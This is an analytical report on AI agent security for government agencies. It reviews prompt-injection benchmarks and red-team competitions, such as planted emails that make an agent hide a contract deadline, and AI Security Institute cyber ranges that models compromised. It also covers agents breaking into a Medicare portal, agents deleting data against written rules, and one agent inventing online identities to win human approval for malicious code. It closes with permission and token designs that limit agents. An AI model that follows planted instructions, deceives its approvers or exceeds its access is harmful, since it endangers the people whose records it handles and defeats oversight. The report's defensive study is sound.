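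Duncan Greatwood of Xage Security, another vendor, told Nextgov/FCW that agencies should put technical limits around an agent rather than rely on telling it what not to do. Written instructions failed at Replit and PocketOS, which supports his view.

### Agents with and without permission

None of the organizations in these records had given the agents access. The records are therefore most relevant to agencies that haven't connected an agent to anything, because other people's agents may still probe their websites during routine work such as comparing school statistics. Most known attempts on government websites were crude and failed, but the Medicare agent got in. No one can calculate an incident rate from these records. OpenAI's "billions" of runs would make the known incidents look extremely rare, but its review was still going on in late September, and nobody knows how many incidents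 it has missed.

These records contain almost nothing about how an agent with a valid login would behave. It might have less reason to break in. Transluce's agents took extreme measures to get statistics that were public but hard to retrieve, which gives some support to the Digital Corps fellows' argument that agencies should offer official MCP servers for open data. But an agent with write access to benefit claims can do serious damage without breaking into anything.

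The agents that federal employees use also run with more safeguards than the ones that escaped. The GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies a few weeks after the July intrusion, through a version of ChatGPT cleared for federal use, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). When OpenAI repeated its hacking test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. But OpenAI was testing its own models, and it didn't state in its post how often they still compromised infrastructure.

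The UK government's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, the news agency AAP reported. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI agent took the other two. The agents had permission to use the internet, according to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, and the institute found no real-world harm. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of runs, but this was one demanding test, so the rate can't be used to predict how an agent would handle veterans' paperwork. In the worst case, though, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human to approve it, which should concern any agency that relies on a person's approval as its main safeguard.

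## Experiments on hijacked agents and on reach inside a network

In laboratory tests of planted instructions, researchers write the hostile documents themselves, so they can count the failed attacks that incident reports and traffic records mostly miss. They report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Published rates range from under 1% to over 90%, partly because the models differ, but the rates also depend heavily on what the researchers counted as an attempt and how hard they worked on the attack.

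### How AgentDojo tests an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for many later tests. Each case pairs a user task with an injected goal. In the banking setting, for example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a text file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The researchers put the attacker's text where the agent will read it during the task, such as in the file with the bill. The agent works with simulated tools that change simulated accounts. When it finishes, one short program checks whether the transfer the attacker wanted went through, and another checks whether the user's bill got paid.

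These success checks examine the state of the accounts rather than using a language model to judge the result. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this approach because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judging model.

AgentDojo pairs every user task in a setting with every goal injected there. In the original version, 40 office tasks and 6 goals made 240 cases, and team chat, travel and banking added 105, 140 and 144, for a total of 629. Because these cases recombine 97 tasks and 27 goals, they are less varied than 629 separate scenarios would be. AgentDojo has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The paper also describes a control in which researchers give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request to see whether it can do the job. If it can't, a failed attack is no evidence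 that the agent resisted.

The 2024 rates are dated, but they show how much one model's score can vary. GPT-4o carried out the injected goal in 47.7% of cases when the hostile text named the user and the model correctly, and in 23.2% when it got the user's name wrong. Attacks in the team-chat setting worked 92% of the time, but one travel goal that required two unrelated harmful steps was never achieved. Stronger models were easier to hijack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it.

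### The NIST evaluation

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports results from an extended version of AgentDojo that CAISI made. CAISI tested an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

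CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to write attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, and the success rate rose to 81%. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for. Since the model hadn't changed, the earlier 11% mostly measured its resistance to attacks already in circulation.

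CAISI also added goals closer to what an agency would fear, including exporting a user's files in bulk and running a program from an untrusted address. The average success rate across five injected goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing data and leaving a ransom note, was 57%, but the risks differed greatly. The malicious program ran in a high share of attempts and could enable almost any further attack, while large-scale data theft succeeded less often but would do great damage.

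The average success rate was 57% when CAISI tried each attack once. A model can respond differently to the same text each time, so CAISI tried each attack 25 times, and the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, each attack would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, so some attacks must have failed all 25 times.

### The Gray Swan competitions

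Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a much larger test from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with AISI among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, and more than 62,000 succeeded. In one simulation, a user persuaded a medical assistant to open another patient's records, much like the benefits claimant who reaches a stranger's file.

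Those totals give a success rate of about 3.4%, but the paper reports an average of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts, and one session can probably contain several attempts. This difference matters when comparing the figure with results from other tests. By the session measure, indirect injection succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks through the chat window 5.7%. Indirect attacks aimed at a forbidden action succeeded most often, at 36.8%.

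Contestants broke every model on every type of harmful behavior they targeted. Gray Swan and AISI later selected 4,700 strong attacks from the competition and ran them against 19 models. With a single query, the models violated their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviors, and with 10 queries most models approached 100%. An attacker with a collection of proven attacks could expect similar results, but an attacker without one would need more attempts.

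A follow-up competition tested only indirect injection and made success harder for the attacker. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A planted marketing email leads the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

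The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called business tools, in areas such as healthcare and finance, were easier to hijack (4.8%) than coding agents (2.5%).

The headline rates count only harmful actions that stayed hidden, so for some purposes they are too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those actions stayed hidden. Even the more robust models took it in 1% to 3% of attempts. If an agent redirects a claimant's payments to a thief, the claimant loses the money whether or not the agent mentions the change, although mentioning it gives a caseworker a chance to reverse it.

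In other respects the rates are probably too high. Contestants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew which tool call they had to trigger. An outsider who writes to an agency would have to guess at both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the one model tested in both modes resisted somewhat better with it on.

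| Test | Rate for one attempt | After repeated or adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, office tasks | 11% with the strongest known attack | 81% with attacks written for the model |
| CAISI, five injected goals | 57% | 80% within 25 attempts |
| 2025 competition, selected attacks | 20% to 60% of behaviors | Nearly 100% for most models within 10 queries |
| Follow-up competition | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model | Opus 4.5 broken in 13 of 37 scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 |

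*CAISI's Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that robustness to hijacking didn't rise uniformly with capability. An agency can't assume that the model with the best scores on other tasks is also the hardest to hijack. Training seems to matter more than capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have similar scores on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often.

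Attacks that work on a robust model tend to work on other models too. Dziemian and colleagues reran, on other models, the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and 44% to 81% of them succeeded on each model. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A patient attacker therefore has a reason to start with the most robust model.

### Newer tests with workplace tools

The models in the follow-up competition date from 2025, and developers have released several generations since. Newer benchmarks suggest that the problem persists, though their results depend heavily on how the hostile text reaches the agent.

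*INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark, reports an average success rate of 19.6% when a language model judges the outcome and 15.4% when a fixed check does. The scoring method alone accounts for the difference of about four points. The models tested include some as old as Claude 3 Haiku as well as GPT-5.4, so the average does not describe any single product an agency might buy.

In *LivePI* (2026), injections by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. Injections through a group chat worked on every model, which the researchers attribute at least partly to the way the agent software handles chat messages. Injections planted in shared code snippets never succeeded against four of the models, but succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 20% of cases. An agency that tested its agent only with hostile emails could get a reassuring result and miss the risk of connecting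 the same agent to its staff chat. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) examines this concern by testing each of 13 models from six providers in all four AgentDojo settings and on two routes of attack.

*NetInjectBench* (2026) comes closest to the work of an IT department. It tests agents that operate a computer network and read material such as support tickets, logs and instruction manuals. An agent fails if it carries out an operation authorized only by this untrusted text. For example, a ticket might state that a manager has already approved a change. This could fool even a careful employee, although the employee could call the manager to check.

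Developers now build such tests into their release process. Before the AI company Reflection released its Beam model in November 2026, Gray Swan tested it for prompt injection, including through a public bug bounty, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report's summary states that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that figure mainly measures how the model responds when the person in the conversation asks for something harmful. It doesn't measure how often Beam would obey an instruction hidden in someone else's letter, so a buyer would need to look for the injection results separately.

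### From one document to a thousand

A low success rate can still lead to a hijacking if an agent reads enough hostile documents. If each document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hijacking the agent, the chance that 1,000 of them all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%.

The same formula applies to the rates from the follow-up competition:

| Success rate per hostile document | At least one success in 10 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
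|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the example) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The difference between the two models matters a great deal for an agency that gets 10 hostile documents a year, and hardly at all for one that gets 1,000. These figures count only hostile documents, and most letters to a benefits agency are not hostile. Laboratory experiments can't measure what share of an agency's letters are. If one letter in 1,000 is hostile and one hostile letter in 1,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one hijacking reaches 63% after about a million letters, which a large agency could receive in a year.

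The calculation assumes that every document has the same chance of success and that the outcomes are independent. CAISI's 25 repetitions and the follow-up competition both contradict this. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, and every attempt failed in 24 of the 37 scenarios. If they had spread those attempts evenly, and each had the same 0.5% chance of success, every attempt would have failed in only about 7 scenarios. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

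When outcomes are linked, hijackings come in clusters. If an attacker sends 1,000 copies of one letter and the model treats every copy alike, either all of them succeed or none do. If one letter design in 1,000 works, the chance of any hijacking is 0.1%, compared with 63% when outcomes are independent. The average number of hijackings is one in both cases. An agency whose agents all run on one model is exposed to clustered hijackings.

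Real attackers may do better than the formula predicts because they learn. CAISI raised its attack success rate from 11% to 81% in one round of adaptation. In the follow-up competition, successes against each model kept growing roughly in step with attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. Dziemian and colleagues also found one attack template that worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models with minimal changes.

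They may also do worse, because a contestant sees the agent's response at once and can revise the text within minutes, while a claimant who uploads a letter may wait weeks for an answer that reveals nothing about what the agent did. The agency may also have changed the model by then.

### The hardest simulated network

Injection tests measure how easily an outsider can take control of an agent, but not how far a capable agent could get if it attacked the network around it. AISI studies that with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model is explicitly told to break into.

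On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every completed run without human help. The range imitates a company network and has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network had gone through a security design review and that nobody had planted a way in.

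GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded. Twelve runs are a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20, though even that rate would be a large increase over GPT-5.6 Sol's.

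The attack could also be cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. Some coverage gives the impression that this was typical. For example, the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a time that matches the fastest of the 12 runs.

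The task was easier than a real intrusion with the public version of the model because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned. The extra access makes the result weaker evidence about attackers who start outside a network, but it matters less for an agent that an agency has already given a login.

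The effect of the safeguards is harder to judge. They should block such an instruction from many ordinary users, and AISI says its results don't describe the models with safeguards on. But the OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face in July were also running with reduced safeguards, in OpenAI's own test. An agency that buys the public version has more protection than those models had, provided the safeguards also work when the instruction to attack comes from a planted document.

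The pace of change may matter more to agencies than the result itself. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Eight months later, two models could beat a hardened one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised AISI on its harder simulations, responded by urging organizations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Federal systems last reviewed for security in 2025 were reviewed before any model had completed even the easier simulation.

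### Monitoring, permissions and motives

AISI wrote that its April cyber ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy had better controls but still no defenders. A watchful security team might have stopped some of the 23 successful runs partway, though nobody knows how many. The team would have to act quickly. Services Australia's staff took almost 36 hours to find OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal, and the fastest Zero Energy run took about a sixth of that time.

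Monitoring would also make it less likely that one of many planted documents succeeds. In the formula, the attacker can send the thousandth letter whatever happened to the first 999. An agency that noticed the third letter could block the sender, warn other agencies and look for copies. This only works if failed attempts leave a record that someone reads. An agent that ignores a planted instruction without reporting it protects one file but gives the agency no warning.

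Permissions also differ between tests and live systems. In AgentDojo, the simulated bank makes the transfer if the agent calls the right tool. A live payment system might block it because the user's token doesn't cover that account, or because a new payee needs a second approval. Some hijackings that count as successes in a test would then do no harm. But if the agent runs under a service account with broad access, one successful hijacking could expose far more than the few files in a simulated office. An agency can only find out which applies by testing its own agent with its own credentials, preferably on a copy of the system.

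Attackers' motives are the hardest thing to simulate. Contestants in the follow-up competition shared a $40,000 prize pool and lost only a few minutes when an attempt failed. Someone who redirects a single benefit payment might earn less than a good contestant, but a large database of personal records could attract criminals or foreign intelligence services who would spend much more than the prize pool on one target. Contestants also don't risk prosecution, whereas someone who uploads a hostile letter through a claimant account has usually given the agency a name and address, unless the account is stolen.

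## Surveys, logs and scans of agents in use

Usage logs, server scans and surveys offer a partial view of the everyday agent use that incident catalogs leave out.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic can count some agent activity because its customers' agents run on its models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that agents made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic had Claude classify each call based on the developer's instructions and the conversation up to that point.

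About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These numbers are reassuring, but they come from a company that sells agents, and the figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude's classifications of work as having no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes classified work as having human involvement when there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate as an upper bound, although a customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The term "safeguard" also covers controls of very different strength, and even the unenforced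 written rule at Replit might have counted as an approval requirement.

At a rate of 0.8%, agents that make a million calls a month would take about 8,000 irreversible actions each month. Most would presumably be intended, like the emails, and the study doesn't count errors. The rate could be much higher at a benefits agency. Nearly half of the calls in the study are for software engineering, where an agent may edit files dozens of times in one task, and each edit is a separate call. An agent that looks up one record and submits one claim makes only two calls, and the second may be hard to undo.

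People supervised harder work less closely. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

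Anthropic concludes that these users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action. Watching works only if there is time to step in, and the PocketOS deletion took 9 seconds. Anthropic also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to check, because a developer can run it and see whether it works. A caseworker can't test a benefits decision that way.

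Some of the riskier calls involved retrieving patients' medical records or deploying fixes to production websites. Anthropic can't tell how many of these were real, because a test with simulated patients looks the same in its logs.

### From reading to writing

In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute studied agents by looking at the tools that developers give them. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyze it, and action tools, which change something. Human experts agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

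Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Software tools account for 90% of the downloads, so the rise suggests that write access has become normal at least among programmers. This is consistent with Anthropic's 0.8%, since developers can usually undo a file edit.

Many of the popular tools are also very broad. Tools on servers that give access to an open-ended environment, such as a web browser or a whole computer, made up 14% of the tools and 45% of the downloads. Least privilege is hard to apply to such a tool because its developer never listed what it may do. Servers with a narrower purpose can also have overly broad access. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) describes a blog-publishing server that runs commands on its host computer. An attacker who took control of it could reach entire code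 repositories and the credentials stored in them.

Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and someone can install a tool without an agent ever using it. The figures also miss connectors built into products such as Claude's chat application. Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, so they are weak evidence about the agents inside a bank or an agency.

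### MCP servers that anyone can reach

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for remote MCP servers that were already running. They found 28,715 candidates through two search engines that index internet-connected systems, sent each one the opening message of an MCP session, and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly.

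Of these, 40.55% offered their tools to anyone without requiring a credential. Another 29% relied on a fixed token or API key, which can last as long as the tokens stolen from Drift. The remaining 30.45% used OAuth.

A server for public documents, like GPO's for GovInfo, can reasonably let anyone in. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one company had meant its server for internal use, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 customer records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

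In a smaller scan, described in *Exposed by Design*, the independent security researcher Padilla (2026) found 640 servers during July 2026, tested 414 of them and reported that 91.8% lacked OAuth. The paper later calls this the rate of "unauthenticated" servers, but a server without OAuth may still require a key. Padilla counted servers whose tools needed no credential in only one round, and found 106 out of 464.

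| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Tools open without any credential | 41% of 7,973 | 23% of 464 |
| No OAuth, though perhaps a key | 70% of 7,973 | 92% of 414 |

The two scans' results differ in both rows, with each scan higher in one. Padilla searched software registries and MCP directories as well as search engines, so the scans probably covered different kinds of servers. Neither is a random sample. Padilla also cites an estimate that there were more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints in May 2026.

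Many of the servers may have been short-lived experiments, since 193 of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on July 21 were gone three days later. Only 9 of the 41 that Padilla had rated critical disappeared. Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to let a caller run commands on the server without a credential. That count relied at least partly on the tools' names and descriptions, and Padilla doesn't report how many servers had these tools.

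This is partly because the first version of MCP required no authentication, since developers mostly ran servers on their own computers, where no outsider could connect. A revision in March 2025 made OAuth the standard for remote servers, but Padilla points out that a developer can still put one online without it.

Servers that use OAuth also have flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in every one. They could fully test only these 119 out of 2,428 servers and had to skip 316 because of strict company access controls, so better-protected servers are probably underrepresented. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) found that some developers had left working API keys in the published code of MCP servers.

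Scans from outside can't detect a server on an agency's internal network, where a careful agency would put one that reads benefit records. They can show that developers often skip authentication, but not whether an agency has done so or whether anyone has used an open server to steal something.

### What federal inventories count

Federal agencies must report their uses of AI each year. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop puts the increase at nearly 70%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. The two outlets apparently used different versions of the 2024 inventory.

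Neither total measures how many agents can read or change federal records. A "use case" can be any kind of AI, from a system that sorts documents to an agent with a login. One entry can cover a single analyst or a whole department. The total also includes pilots, projects that haven't started and the roughly 9% that agencies have retired, but leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

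Commercial products are another gap. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf AI in consolidated form because individual entries would be impracticable. This is understandable for AI that comes with ordinary office software, but an agent that an agency builds in such software and connects to a database might never get its own entry.

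The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, says in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. But the report covers how agencies buy AI, so it doesn't fill the gap. Even the count of AI uses has needed correcting. In an earlier audit of 23 civilian agencies' AI inventories, GAO told 15 to add missing information and bring their data into line with federal guidance.

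*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents in depth, in six categories that include autonomy and control, evaluation, and safety. Buyers can use it to compare products, but it doesn't show how many customers have connected the agents to live records, or with what permissions.

### Surveys by companies with something to sell

Stein cites a research survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of those who deploy agents typically let them take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. The commercial surveys are more alarming but deserve little weight, because most come from companies that sell a remedy.

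*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that a research firm conducted for Cequence Security, which sells API security products. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the organizations, and 29% reported a measurable impact. Near misses, which 36% had caught before any material harm, seem to account for most of the difference between those two figures.

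*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a figure of 95% from a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, which sells threat-detection software. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a third survey, of 1,100 decision-makers, in which three in four organizations had an "AI-related security issue or warning sign" in the past year. The figures of 65%, 75% and 95% measure different things. Counting a "warning sign" sets a much lower threshold than counting only cases where an agent changed the wrong record.

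The respondents may not know the answers either. In the Cequence survey, 47% had no reliable list of their agents, and 46% couldn't easily produce a record of what one agent had done in the past 30 days. Some who reported no trouble may have had some they didn't notice. In the survey Zorz covers, 84% said they could see how their AI systems reach data, but only 49% could audit every action an agent takes.

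Answers about an organization's own shortcomings are more believable, because respondents have little reason to exaggerate them. In the Cequence survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents access on a least-privilege basis. Many had also left credentials and production access in place after abandoning a pilot. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) cites a Syskit study in which only 43% of organizations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. Syskit sells software for managing Microsoft 365, so the exact percentage may be inaccurate, but the overall finding is consistent with the case reports.

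### Are the published incidents typical?

The published incidents are almost certainly a small part of the total. Wang and colleagues studied 72 incidents with real-world harm, spanning January 2025 to October 2026. In the Cequence survey of only 202 organizations, about 59 reported a measurable impact. Even if most of those impacts were minor, such as an afternoon spent restoring files, the two numbers are hard to reconcile unless most incidents stay private.

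A search for smaller incidents also finds more of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, 205 of them from GitHub issue reports. It confirmed harm in 158, more than twice the number in the catalog by Wang and colleagues, although it covered only files and stopped in March 2026.

The number of reports is rising, but so is use. Wang and colleagues considered 199 incidents for their experiments, some of them demonstrations or vendors' own tests. Those without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. In a later study, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Journalists and researchers are also looking harder for incidents. The rise in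 reports therefore doesn't show that a given task has become more dangerous.

The published incidents seem to have common causes but unusual severity. Broad permissions, fixed keys and missing records appear in the scans and surveys as well as the case reports. The loss of a whole production database is probably rare among the many millions of actions that agents take, while smaller errors that someone notices and repairs are probably routine. These conclusions apply mainly to software companies, where most of the data comes from.

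The available data don't support even that rough judgment for federal agencies. To work out its own rate, an agency would need a full list of its agents, a log of what each one changed and a count of the records staff later had to correct.

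## Proposed permission models: identities, tokens, gateways and approvals

An agency can't count its agents or trace what each one changed if they all log in through the same service account. It also can't rely on instructions alone, since the agents at Replit and PocketOS broke written rules that nothing else enforced. Engineers have proposed several ways to enforce limits in software outside the agent, so that any forbidden call it makes will fail.

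A small task is enough to compare them. A customer of an online shop has moved and asks the support agent to change the delivery address. The model writes a tool call with a customer number and the new address. It may get the customer number wrong. Someone may have planted text in an order note that makes the agent redirect parcels to a thief. Or the thief may bypass the agent with a credential stolen from the shop.

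### Computer permissions and five levels of privilege

Computers already separate the program that requests an action from the software that decides whether to allow it. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user and its tools to system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. The software around the model acts as the kernel, the core of the operating system, which grants or refuses those requests. Rewording a request won't make a kernel open a protected file. Phones treat apps in much the same way, and an app can't read the contact list until the phone's owner allows it.

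A phone app with access to contacts may be able to read all of them, and an agent permission called "customer records" would be just as broad. But a phone app is at least a fixed program, while many agents also load "skills", written descriptions of how to reach a goal. Pirch and colleagues point out that one skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. Reviewing a skill before installation therefore doesn't show what the agent will do with it, so the calls have to be checked as they happen.

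Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, list five levels at which a developer can narrow an agent's privileges. Applied to the shop, they look like this:

| Level | Limit in the address case |
|---|---|
| Tool | The agent has a lookup tool and an address tool, but no refund tool |
| Call | It can use the address tool only when the current step calls for it |
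| Argument | The call may contain only this customer's number and the address fields |
| Data | The lookup returns the name and current address, without card details or past orders |
| Delegation | A helper agent that checks postal codes can't save anything |

A shop that stops at the first level has an agent with few tools, but the address tool can still change any customer's record.

### A separate identity for each agent

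*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every agent have exactly one identifier of its own. When the shop starts its support agent, a provisioning service checks the software and the machine it runs on, then issues a credential tied to a cryptographic key. The credential expires quickly, and the service renews it automatically. The agent's software presents the credential to the customer database. The model must never have access to the credential, so that planted text can't trick it into revealing it. The paper calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agents, because a key works for whoever holds it and usually stays valid for a long time.

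The shop's identity staff decide which agents receive credentials, and the database owner decides what each identity may do there. The log then records the support agent's actions under its own identity instead of a general application account. If that agent starts changing the wrong records, staff can suspend it and leave the refund agent running.

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping a register of each agent's owner, purpose and permitted tools, and reapproving an agent whenever someone adds a tool. A new tool extends what the agent can do even if the agent's code hasn't changed. They also warn that staff will set up agents unofficially if registration is too much work, and an unregistered agent may use an employee's login or a shared key.

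An identity alone doesn't stop a support agent from using the wrong customer number, because the agent serves every customer and needs access to all their records. The log will accurately record the mistaken change, but not who asked for it. Surapani and colleagues find this gap in Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, where a company can trace each call to the agent's role but not to the person behind it. They cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. Strata sells identity software, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

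The proposal is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group has adopted the text by Kasselman and colleagues for further work under a new name, and the content may still change.

### Tokens that name both the customer and the agent

OAuth token exchange, an existing internet standard, can supply the missing name. The shop would use the procedure that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out:

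1. The customer signs in, and the shop's authorization server (the service that issues tokens) gives the application a token for that customer.
2. When the agent needs to change the address, the application sends the authorization server the customer's token and the agent's own.
3. The authorization server checks whether this agent may act for this customer. It then issues a new token that names the customer as the subject and the agent as the actor, and that covers only address changes in the customer database.
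4. The database's API accepts the call for that customer's record alone and logs both names.

The new token can be very short-lived. In an example in the standard, it expires after 60 seconds.

The application could also send only the customer's token. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the database can't distinguish the agent from the customer. The address would still change correctly, but if the customer later denied requesting it, the shop's log wouldn't show which of them had made the change. If the token names both the customer and the agent, which they call delegation, the shop can see that the agent made the change on the customer's behalf.

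If the model writes the wrong customer number, the database refuses the call because the number doesn't match the token. A stolen token works for a minute, and only on one customer's address, whereas the tokens stolen from Drift worked until someone revoked them. The shop must still protect the longer-lived credentials it uses to obtain new tokens, because a thief with the agent's credential and a store of customers' tokens could request a new token for each customer.

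The token doesn't stop an agent from following a planted note that asks for a change to the same customer's address, because the customer and the permission both match and the token hasn't expired. OAuth permissions, known as scopes, are short labels that each service defines, and a label such as "address.write" doesn't specify which new address the customer wanted. A newer OAuth standard lets a token carry the details of a single transaction. Surapani and colleagues point out that services have no shared vocabulary for those details and no standard way to derive them from a customer's sentence. Some researchers are testing systems that compute permissions from the text of the task.

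Token exchange has two other gaps. Canceling the customer's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens that the authorization server issued from it, which is one more reason to keep those tokens short-lived. The standard also requires a database to base its decision on the current actor in a chain of agents and treat earlier ones as background information. If a letter-reading agent passes a request to the address agent, the token can list both, but the database can't refuse the change on the grounds that the letter-reading agent started it. An investigator could still use the list afterwards.

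Developers don't yet record these relationships in a uniform way either. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal from April, that existing standards define no consistent format across token types. Two services may therefore both support delegation but be unable to process each other's tokens.

### MCP authorization in 2026

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), whose current version is dated July 28, sets the rules for connections between an agent's client and an MCP server. When the shop's client first contacts the server without a token, the server rejects the request and indicates where to get one. The user signs in through a browser and approves the access. The client then receives a token issued for that server and sends it with every request. The server must check that the token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass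 on any other token. The shop's customer server must therefore reject a token issued for its calendar server.

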